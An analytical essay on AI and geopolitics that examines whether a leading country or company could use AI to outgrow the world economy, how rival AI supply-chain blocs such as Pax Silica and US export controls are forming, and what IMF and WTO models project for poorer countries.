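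A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to restrain its own companies. When an American firm sells robots to a German one, both firms profit, and German engineers learn something about making them. The American government would have to ban such sales, or make the buyers pay for the knowledge too, across the whole economy. Americans would be poorer in the short run, and many would object to shutting out friendly democracies.

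Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would have abundant mental work to sell, and it would be most valuable when combined with those factories and workers. Davidson expects American AI systems to show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, where the government could tax the output. A single AI company might still collect most of the profit, but if several competed, the German firms could keep much more of it.

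Kokotajlo doubts that other countries could keep up by copying the leader. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, a rival six months behind would be behind by 50 years of progress at the old pace. By the time foreign engineers had worked out how to make one of the leader's products, it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would have replaced the researchers who might leak secrets.

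*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) made a similar argument about AI projects. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain supports the argument less well, because it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo's explanation is that a whole economy is much harder to keep secret than one AI project.

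He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A fixed stock of secrets gives a shorter lead when everyone makes discoveries faster. If the world makes 10 discoveries a year, 30 secret ones give a three-year lead. If it makes 100 a year, the same 30 give a lead of less than four months. A leader that relies mostly on public discoveries will therefore see its lead shrink, and it can avoid this only by making a large part of the world's discoveries itself.

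Davidson replies to Kokotajlo that foreign engineers would have AI too. If AI makes design 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since people who copy a product start with clues about how it works. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be true if other countries had similar AI, but he expects them not to have it in time.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far behind the followers' AI is, and for how long. The best open-weight models are currently some months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, followers can copy a great deal at today's pace, but they might be hopelessly far behind if AI research sped up a hundredfold. Davidson expects such a burst of software progress to end eventually, after which other countries would get equally good AI. These countries would still have time to catch up if building robots and factories took several more years.

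For now, it seems more reasonable to conclude, as Davidson does, that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from a US-led alliance that extended existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might also try it.

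### Who would be excluded next

Countries invited into such an alliance would have a reason to hesitate, because a smaller group of members could later exclude them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

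Davidson doubts that this would stop them. Some might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and others might use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds it more convincing that a shared belief in democracy could hold an alliance together, and that within a single country the government could prevent one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

The point about governments is stronger than the one about beliefs. Allies can use a common ideology to decide whom to exclude first, but not how to divide their gains, so a member with most of the AI could still leave the others behind. A government can forbid this within its borders, at least while it controls the companies and officials who would have to obey.

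### Unclaimed resources in space

A country that outgrew the others might lose its lead when it ran out of new technology to discover. Davidson suggests that it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology could collect the rest, and raw materials were not a constraint, output could rise about a billionfold.

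Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when it becomes possible to claim the solar system's energy, and it claims 90 per cent of that energy. Other countries could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. In the earlier example, where both economies stopped growing at 600, the larger one would have about eight years to claim its share.

Access to space is a much stronger reason to expect a country's lead to last than to expect a country to gain one, since it would not necessarily make any country dominant. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries realised how much those resources mattered and tried to stop it from taking more. Its share would grow only if arriving first let it claim far more than latecomers could. Davidson finds this plausible but does not settle the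 question.

### Whether a single company could do it

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. To get one, it might buy up most of the world's compute and lobby for rules that kept others out. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all mental work, including work that people do now.

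A company with the leading AI would still need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, which is more than any company could buy. Suppose instead that the company acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build more of themselves. That is slightly more than all of Anthropic's disclosed future spending commitments. If the robots and factories doubled every month, and a rival took nine months to catch up with the company's AI, the company would have $512 trillion of them by then.

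Doubling every month is a very strong assumption. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if no one else grew.

Davidson later decided that the nine months should start after the burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much more capable and might design faster-growing machines. In a version he considered more realistic, the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion. Even if its machines doubled every month, it would reach only $16 trillion. Davidson would still bet against the company reaching $400 trillion, which would require its machines to double about every 17 days on average.

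A company would have one clear advantage over a country. It could refuse any sale that helped others copy its technology, while a country's firms would compete to make those sales. But the company's own government could tax it, break it up or take it over, and would have a strong military reason to do so once the company's factories could produce weapons on a national scale.

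## What divides AI production into rival blocs

An American-led alliance of the kind Davidson describes has begun to form, though it is still loose. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and China stops many of its companies from using American chips. But American companies run Chinese AI models, some countries buy from both sides, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in November.

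### What a lasting bloc needs

A bloc needs enough chips, energy and AI models to supply its own economy, and enough customers to pay for them. It also has to control something that outsiders need and can't easily replace. Otherwise, it would only lose some sales by shutting them out. A bloc can hold together without outgrowing everyone else, so it doesn't need the share that Davidson's argument requires, which is more than half of world output.

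Members must also gain more by keeping to the bloc's rules than by trading with both sides. This is hard to achieve, because a country that can buy from anyone takes the best offer at each step, so good products alone will never make it exclusive. Somebody has to make access conditional. Let G be what a country would lose each year if the bloc cut it off and it had to use the best substitutes. Let O be what it could gain by also dealing with the other side, and p the chance that the bloc would cut it off for doing so. The country keeps to the rules if

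pG > O

Suppose American chips are worth $10 billion a year more to a country than the best substitutes, and the country could earn $2 billion a year by hosting data centres for Chinese companies. It will turn the Chinese companies away only if it thinks hosting them would create more than a 20 per cent chance of losing the American chips. If Chinese chips improve until the American advantage is worth only $4 billion a year, that chance has to exceed 50 per cent.

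Many divisions in the AI market don't create rival blocs. Apple uses Alibaba's AI in China and OpenAI's elsewhere, but a company doesn't join a bloc by changing suppliers to suit local conditions. Differences in privacy laws between countries make selling abroad more expensive, but they don't shut foreign companies out.

A country can build its own data centres or train a model in its own language without joining a bloc, as long as it goes on trading with whomever it likes. Governments announced many such "sovereign AI" programmes in 2024 and 2025 (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, 2026). Trisha Ray, one of the contributors, warns that rebuilding everything from data centres to models at home is expensive and impractical. Such a programme can even weaken a bloc, because a country with its own suppliers has less to lose by leaving.

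### The supply chain, step by step

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Nvidia dominates the market for the advanced chips that China needs, but it relies heavily on critical minerals whose world market China dominates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*. A shortage can quickly disrupt manufacturers that hold small stocks. When China began requiring export licences for several rare earths in 2025, some foreign car factories ran out of magnets within weeks. Other countries can open mines and refineries, but these take years to build.

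The next step is the machines that make chips, for which the Dutch company ASML is the most important supplier. Japanese and American firms make other essential equipment. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Dutch and Japanese alignment with American export controls among the arrangements that preceded the present alliance. That alignment is incomplete. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Senate is considering a proposal to compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Withholding machines works slowly because a factory can keep using the ones it has, though it will struggle to make more advanced chips.

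Nvidia and TSMC are the best-known chip firms, but they depend on others. In a 2026 comparison of the American and Chinese supply chains, the consulting firm BCG finds that South Korea controls roughly 80 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which goes into nearly every AI chip that TSMC makes. The British company Arm owns designs used in about half of the ordinary processor capacity at the largest cloud companies.

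Withholding chips from a country limits how much AI it can train and run, but also gives it a strong reason to make its own chips. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised to answer users on Huawei's Ascend chips, although it still did at least part of the training on Nvidia chips. Switching to Huawei's chips is hard to reverse, because most commercial AI code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would need rewriting to run on them.

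The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer's access immediately, wherever the customer is. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and China generates twice as much as the United States. China can't use this to put pressure on the United States, which doesn't buy Chinese electricity, but plentiful power helps China make up for less efficient chips.

A company can also cut off access to a closed model at once, because the model runs on servers the company controls, but it can't take back an open-weight model that customers have already downloaded. Applications are usually the easiest step to replace, since a firm that loses one chatbot or accounting tool can often buy another.

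BCG's figures, with CFR's comparison of electricity, give a rough idea of how well each country could supply itself:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 gigawatts | 31 gigawatts |
| Computing power suited to AI (China = 1) | 8 | 1 |
| Capital spending by top technology companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | $63 billion |
| Electricity generated (United States = 1) | 1 | 2 |
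| Price of the top model per million tokens, May 2026 | $11.25 | $1.71 |

China also has many customers. BCG cites a projection that China would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. It mainly lacks advanced chips, while the United States lacks secure supplies of minerals and depends on foreign firms for machines, memory and manufacturing. Each can therefore seriously harm the other by cutting off supplies, which gives both a good reason to threaten more cutoffs than they carry out.

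BCG concludes that the two supply chains are becoming incompatible and that companies may soon have to rely entirely on one. Its evidence is much stronger for companies inside the United States and China than for those elsewhere. BCG accepts that companies in the rest of the world can still mix the two at manageable cost.

### American export controls

The United States has expanded its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022, but not steadily. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it went further and began reviewing exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case,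 instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions for approval include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips.

In May, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the export controls, reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply chips to any company with a Chinese parent. The controls still had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that somebody else owned.

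The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than are used to train frontier models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

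It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing of its own chip purchases. In the inequality, the United States is trying to raise p, the chance that a country is penalised for dealing with both sides.

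Whether it will carry out the threat is less clear. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over servers that may have been sent on from Malaysia to another country. The Associated Press reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Department might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China.

### China's response

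China has responded partly by refusing chips that the United States is willing to sell. BCG reports that China has not allowed major companies, including ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, to deploy the high-end American chips now available for export. State-funded data centres must use only domestic chips.

Restricting imports hurts China in the short run, because it gives up better chips while its own are still scarce. But it guarantees customers for Huawei, and the United States can't threaten to withhold chips that China has stopped buying. American controls and Chinese import restrictions therefore both push Chinese buyers toward domestic chips, even though the two governments want opposite results.

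The Chinese bloc is still mostly China itself. China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, so it is well placed to sell them cheap chips and models. But buying from China does not make these countries members of its bloc if they can also buy from the United States.

### The American controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced AI models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In practice, Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July and describes the wider arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

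The episode is good evidence that the government can withhold a model quickly. It does little to show that a bloc exists, because the order treated British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones, whereas a bloc would have kept its members' access and cut off outsiders.

### How much Pax Silica binds its members

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the EU joined Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had recently adopted measures to strengthen European chip supplies. The EU was apparently trying to depend less on foreign countries while working more closely with the United States, and both aims make sense for a buyer that can't yet supply itself.

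Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says the Pax Silica initiative aims to reduce the world's dependence on China. The *Pax Silica Declaration* consists of shared beliefs and intentions. Its signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" but accept no duty to supply anyone or to stop trading with China. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the declaration as non-binding and finds no new chip policy in it.

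In November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other governments: India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and Britain. The declaration commits them to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure such as ports and power grids. According to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026), they also plan five working groups and intend to coordinate against economic coercion. In China's Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) condemned the group as "an exclusive small circle" and predicted that the members' own companies would lose markets if China were excluded.

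Pax Silica has little money behind it so far. The US State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it had been spent. Even the full sum would be about 0.03 per cent of what the top American technology companies are likely to invest in 2026. Bean argues in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that firm investments and contracts to buy minerals would make the initiative more credible.

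Singapore is the clearest example that membership of Pax Silica does not exempt a country from US chip controls. It was one of the seven founders and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the United States published the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers have called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the supply chain. The United States currently enforces most of these chokepoints alone, sometimes against other members.

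### Trade across the divide

Many American companies use Chinese models, which counts against the expectation that AI production will split into two closed blocs. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among them in a November report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies like the models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. According to BCG, the top Chinese model in May cost less than a sixth as much to run as the top American one, and downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late 2025.

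These models are currently some months behind the best closed ones, but this matters little for many everyday tasks. They also give China less leverage than their popularity suggests. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on American servers even if China forbids further exports, so China could withhold only future versions.

The committee chairs regard Chinese models as a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want the government to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A private company could still use a Chinese model to answer customers' questions, but many government suppliers would have to choose between Chinese models and federal work. The current use of Chinese models is evidence that AI production has not split into rival blocs, though the reaction to that use could help cause a split.

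India is the clearest example of a country that deals with several sides. It signed the San Francisco Declaration and is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic. BCG reports that it also works with the EU on governance, with the United Arab Emirates on computing and, to a lesser degree, with China through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The United States would have much to lose by punishing India for this, because American companies badly want Indian customers.

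The United States and China are also talking. According to Axios, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements, as it reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

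These talks could reduce the risk of an accident or a war, but they are weak evidence against economic blocs because none of the announcements opened the market for chips or models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and still traded very little. Wider diplomacy looks no more promising, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes a large multilateral dialogue on AI in which the United States took part only at working level.

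### What middle powers can do

Countries other than the United States and China have tried several ways to avoid taking orders from either. The EU wants to build an alternative, but it starts a long way behind. BCG finds that Mistral, the EU's leading model developer, had about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. The EU plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI over several years, while American cloud companies are likely to spend more than three times as much in 2026 alone. The planned EU funding is probably too little to match the leaders, but it could give Europe a usable fallback and so weaken threats to cut it off.

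Japan has instead bought a stake in the American supply chain, through its investment group SoftBank, which has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI. BCG warns that stock market listings could make such stakes more valuable but less influential, presumably because American AI companies would depend less on any one investor.

The United Arab Emirates is offering sites for data centres, including a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Nobody can move a finished data centre, which gives the host country some bargaining power. But the chips inside lose value quickly, so the host needs new ones every few years and still depends on American export licences to get them.

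A country that controls an essential input is in a stronger position. If South Korea stopped selling high-bandwidth memory, production of advanced AI chips would soon fall almost everywhere. But Korean memory makers would lose their best customers, and the United States could retaliate, so the threat is more useful for resisting demands than for making them. South Korea could plausibly insist on a guaranteed supply of finished chips in return for its memory, but it could hardly dictate American policy towards China.

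South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain would have more leverage if they bargained together, since the makers of AI systems would have to replace memory, chipmaking machines and processor designs all at once. But like any bloc, the group could lose a member if the United States offered that country a better deal than it would get by staying.

### What would make an alliance split

An alliance is most likely to split if its leader becomes unreliable. Suppose members think there is a chance q that the United States will cut them off even if they obey its rules. The threat of punishment then matters only in the cases where they would otherwise have kept their access, and the condition for staying becomes

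p(1 − q)G > O

In the earlier example, a country with $10 billion at stake turned away $2 billion of Chinese business if accepting it carried more than a 20 per cent chance of punishment. If the country thinks there is an even chance of losing American chips anyway, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. The June order against Anthropic and the November licences for Singapore both give allies reason to raise their estimate of q, the chance of losing the chips anyway.

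Allies may also resent giving up sales to China that American companies make. Washington will find it hard to ask the Netherlands to forgo Chinese orders for chipmaking machines while Nvidia applies for licences to sell H200 chips to China. An ally that expects Washington to make a deal with Beijing would rather make its own deal first.

Some of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision. The Philippines has agreed to host a large industrial hub for Pax Silica, which would cover about 3,000 football fields and use up to 90 million litres of water a day by government estimates. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose the hub, partly because it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Such opposition could lead a later government to withdraw, even if the country as a whole gained from the project.

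The biggest long-term danger to the alliance is that Chinese chips become nearly as good as American ones. Members would then have little to lose by leaving, whatever they had signed. Export controls delay this by denying China the best machines and chips, but they also shield Huawei from American competition, which gives Chinese companies a reason to buy its chips. The controls may hold the alliance together for ten years if they keep the American advantage large for that long, but they will weaken it if their main effect is to make China build substitutes sooner.

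## Which countries gain and lose when AI spreads unevenly

Most countries make neither frontier models nor advanced chips, so they will have to import AI from one bloc or the other. Imported AI could make them richer, as imported machinery did. But machinery helped poor countries catch up with rich ones partly because it needed workers to run it, and poor countries had many people who would work for low pay. AI that replaces workers could take that advantage away.

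### How poor countries caught up

A poor country can buy machines that other countries spent decades inventing. It usually has many people in farming or casual trade who could leave without reducing output much. They produce far more in a factory, and their low wages let the factory undersell producers in rich countries. Export earnings then pay for more machines, and wages rise once spare workers become scarce. Over the past three decades, average incomes in poorer countries moved much closer to those in rich countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) gives trade a central role in this change.

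If machines cost the same everywhere and workers are equally productive, a firm's saving on each item it makes in the poorer country is

saving = h(w₁ − w₂) − s

Here h is the hours of work in each item, w₁ and w₂ are hourly wages in the richer and poorer country, and s is the extra cost per item of shipping and of operating far from customers. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to make, wages are $20 and $2, and s is $1. The firm saves $8 a shirt by producing in the poorer country. If robots reduce the work to three minutes, the firm loses 10 cents a shirt by producing there, although wages there haven't risen. Even if people there worked for nothing, the firm would only break even.

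The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that automation removes poor countries' advantage in labour. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) also warns that factories and services could move back to rich countries, which would undermine export-led growth. The services most at risk include transcription, translation and customer support, which poorer countries can sell over the internet without first building much industry.

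AI could also help such exporters. The WTO points out that AI can make up for a lack of skill or experience, so an accountant in Nairobi might win clients who would previously have hired a more experienced one in London. But if AI can do the whole job, the client can buy it directly instead of hiring an accountant.

A country that loses this route to growth won't necessarily become poorer. Farmers in Kenya already use an app called Nuru to diagnose diseases in cassava and potatoes, and cheap medical advice or tutoring from AI could greatly improve people's lives. But these uses don't earn the foreign currency needed to pay for imported AI. By the theory of comparative advantage, the country should still have something to export, though perhaps at a very low price.

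### The IMF model

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how much each region would gain over ten years. They start from a productivity gain in a benchmark country and scale it for the others:

gain = benchmark gain × (P × E) ÷ (P₀ × E₀) × A

P is a country's preparedness, an index of its digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and capacity for innovation. E is its exposure, the share of its workers in occupations that overlap heavily with what AI can do. About 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries are highly exposed, compared with 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. P₀ and E₀ are the benchmark country's scores. A is access to AI technology, which equals 1 unless something restricts it.

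The American productivity gain is 4.3 per cent over the decade in the high case and 1.5 per cent in the low one. A country with half the American preparedness and half the American exposure would get a quarter of the American gain, or about 1.1 per cent in the high case. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy to see how investment, trade and prices respond.

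| Region | Output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.4% | +1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | +4.7% | +1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| China | +3.5% | +1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | +3.2% | +1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | +3.0% | +1.0% |
| Low-income countries | +2.7% | +0.9% |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but spread over ten years, the difference is only about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. A poor country that was growing two points a year faster than the United States would still be catching up, growing about 1.75 points faster.

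This is weak evidence that catch-up growth will survive, because that growth might end if machines replace workers, and in the model they never do. Instead, AI makes every region more productive. Someone who sews shirts in Bangladesh counts as barely exposed to AI, so Bangladesh gains a little in the model. But if robots could sew shirts in Europe, Bangladesh could lose much of its main export industry. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with China, whose factories may benefit more from AI-controlled robots than a measure based on occupations suggests.

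One result concerns exports. AI makes local services in rich countries, such as health care and education, considerably more productive, which raises wages throughout the economy. Exporters have to match those wages, but they stay competitive because the currency falls in real terms. The dollar falls most against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. People there can buy American goods more cheaply, but their own exports become harder to sell. This slightly slows their progress in catching up with rich countries.

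Cerutti and colleagues also set access to one half for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China, as might happen under wider export restrictions. These countries' output gains fall by about one percentage point on average. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they were better placed to use the technology. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries.

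In another scenario, each emerging or low-income country becomes as well prepared as the best in its group. India, for example, rises from 0.49 on the index to Malaysia's 0.63. This helps these countries, but rich countries still gain more.

### The WTO model

The WTO's projections are much larger. By 2040, world trade would be 34 to 37 per cent higher than without AI, and output 12 to 13 per cent higher. WTO economists added an AI services industry to their model of world trade. This industry uses workers, capital, chips and electricity, and grows to about 2 per cent of world output. In the model, AI lowers the cost of trading across borders, for instance by translating documents and handling customs paperwork, and raises productivity by taking over tasks from workers.

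The WTO's results differ from the IMF's partly because they cover a longer period and partly because they assume larger productivity gains from AI. The WTO uses an estimate by Aghion and Bunel that AI could add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which compounds to nearly 11 per cent over 15 years. In the IMF model's high case, even the United States gains only about 0.4 points a year.

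The scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up in digital technology. In the first, they don't catch up at all. In the second, they close half the gap in infrastructure and policy. In the third, they also close part of the productivity gap with the best-performing region in tasks that use AI.

| Scenario | Income, low-income countries | Income, middle-income countries | Exports, low-income countries | Exports, middle-income countries |
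|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | +8% | +11% | +23.9% | +32.5% |
| Better infrastructure and policy | +11% | +12% | +29.9% | +35.8% |
| Faster technological diffusion as well | +15% | +14% | +31.9% | +37.9% |

High-income countries gain 14 per cent in the first scenario and 12 per cent in the second. Their exports rise by about 36 per cent in all three scenarios.

Better infrastructure and faster diffusion explain only part of the rise in poor countries' gain from 8 to 15 per cent between scenarios. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scenarios also differ in the kind of AI they assume. The first assumes "advanced AI", which mainly helps highly skilled workers, while the others give a larger role to "basic AI", which does more for people with low or medium skills. Poor countries have more of those people, so some of their extra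 gain comes from this assumption and would not follow from building better networks. The same assumption also explains why rich countries gain slightly less in the second scenario.

Closing half the gap would be hard. Only about one person in five in low-income countries has internet access, according to Bacchetta and colleagues, and 8 per cent of those countries have an AI policy, compared with almost 70 per cent of rich ones.

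The projections also depend heavily on what the model includes. A year earlier, the WTO had expected AI to raise trade by 14 per cent by 2040. The new figure is more than twice as large, mainly because the model now includes lower trading costs, an AI services industry that sells heavily across borders, and higher productivity growth. The ranking of the scenarios seems more trustworthy than the size of the projected gains.

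Some countries without their own AI companies could gain by supplying what AI needs. In the projections, world output of electronic equipment rises by up to 40 per cent and electricity output by up to 21 per cent, so exporters of critical minerals or cheap power may gain more than countries whose main resource is labour. The cost of using capital also rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages. Workers of every skill level still earn more than they would without AI, but owners of capital gain most.

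### Countries that connect the blocs

Both models divide countries mainly by how rich and well prepared they are. A country's position between the blocs may matter too. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, find that a split in the world economy slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs and restricting technology, data and investment. Yet countries that keep links with several technology hubs could do better than they would with no split. The paper focuses particularly on the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

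A country can gain from a split between the United States and China even if the split hurts its existing business. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year from assembling servers and hosting data centres while the two trade freely. A split raises its costs and reduces this to $8 billion, but $5 billion of business that Americans and Chinese used to do with each other now goes through the country, so it earns $13 billion.

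Not every country can gain by being a connector, because connectors gain from other countries' losses, and the gain per country shrinks as more of them compete for it. If five similar countries shared the diverted business equally, each would get $1 billion of it and end up with $9 billion, less than before the split.

Some evidence suggests that connector countries attract investment. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) reports that after early 2022, foreign direct investment between politically distant blocs fell by 30 per cent relative to investment within blocs, while investment in connector countries kept pace with investment within blocs. The connectors that benefited most had advantages such as strong manufacturing or indirect access to large markets. These findings cover investment of all kinds, so the same may not happen with AI.

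The poorest countries are badly placed to become connectors. According to *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and “Connector” Countries*, more open and financially developed countries tend to have the widest range of partners, while countries with higher tariffs tend to have a narrower range. Eichengreen and colleagues say that countries in the region they study would need lower AI-related trade costs, better preparation and more local capacity. A connector also needs both sides to tolerate it, because either could restrict supplies to a country it suspected of helping the other.

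### Slow and fast adoption of much more capable AI

Barhoumi and colleagues describe a December 2025 exercise in which the IMF brought together about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts to consider a more drastic change. Participants had to assume that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years and could do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. They then discussed two paths, one with faster global adoption than the other, first under existing policies and then under new ones.

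On the slow path, licensing rules, safety standards, job protection and public hostility hold AI back. Investors lose confidence in 2027, when data centres return less than expected. On the fast path, few rules restrict AI, robots build more robots, and a few large firms dominate the industry. Many companies have hardly any employees.

The participants expected output to grow on both paths, and more on the fast one. They thought rich countries, especially the United States, would gain most, and low-income countries would gain something too. On the fast path, robots bring manufacturing back to rich countries sooner, and capital leaves countries that lack reliable energy, data or clear regulation. Rich countries also need fewer migrants and have stronger political reasons to keep them out. People in poor countries could therefore lose both of the usual ways to earn more from their work, exporting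 what they make and moving to where wages are higher.

Slow adoption might give these countries more time. If regulations delay robots in European factories, a garment exporter can keep its customers longer. Barhoumi and colleagues note that rich countries could face stronger political resistance to AI because more of their workers are exposed to it. But the exporter would need to use the delay to develop something else to sell, and the exercise gives little reason to expect that most exporters could.

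This was a structured discussion, so it produced no estimates of output, and agreement among the participants is not evidence that they were right. It is useful because it assumed AI that can replace most workers, whereas the IMF and WTO models assume far smaller changes. Even in the high case of Cerutti and colleagues, AI adds less than 4 per cent to world output over ten years, which is about 16 months of growth at today's rate of 3 per cent. If full automation made growth accelerate, small initial differences between countries could become enormous, and neither model can be used to estimate how large.

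### Richer but easier to cut off

Higher output in a country doesn't always mean higher income for the people who live there. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 108, but 6 of the additional 8 are profits from foreign-owned data centres and automated factories, so residents gain only 2. The model used by Cerutti and colleagues has no foreign ownership, so it can't capture this difference.

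Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of tax revenue from wages to be most serious in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad. Workers there pay less tax when AI replaces them, and the government may struggle to make up the loss by taxing profits, because much of the profit goes to companies that can move it elsewhere.

A country can lose bargaining power even if AI raises its residents' income. Suppose their income is 100 without AI and 108 with it, after paying a foreign supplier. Over several years, hospitals, banks and the tax office reorganise around the AI and dismiss the people who used to do the work. If the supplier then withdrew, income would fall to 95, because the old skills and procedures would be gone. The supplier could raise its price by almost 13 before the country would be better off refusing. That would leave residents with little more than 95, less than the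 100 they would have had if the country had never adopted the AI.

Cerutti and colleagues treat restricted access as a smaller productivity gain from the start. This is a sensible way to estimate what a country loses if it never gets the best AI, but it omits the greater harm of losing AI the country already depends on. It also omits the effect of a threat that nobody carries out. A government that fears a cutoff may change its vote at the United Nations or drop a tax on the supplier without any visible fall in its output.

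Losing export industries makes this worse. Foreign firms that need a country's workers lose something if relations break down. Once robots have replaced those workers, the firms hardly need the country, though it still needs foreign AI. So a country that gained only 3 per cent from AI but supplied a mineral that chip makers couldn't easily replace might have more economic power than one that gained 8 per cent and supplied nothing essential.

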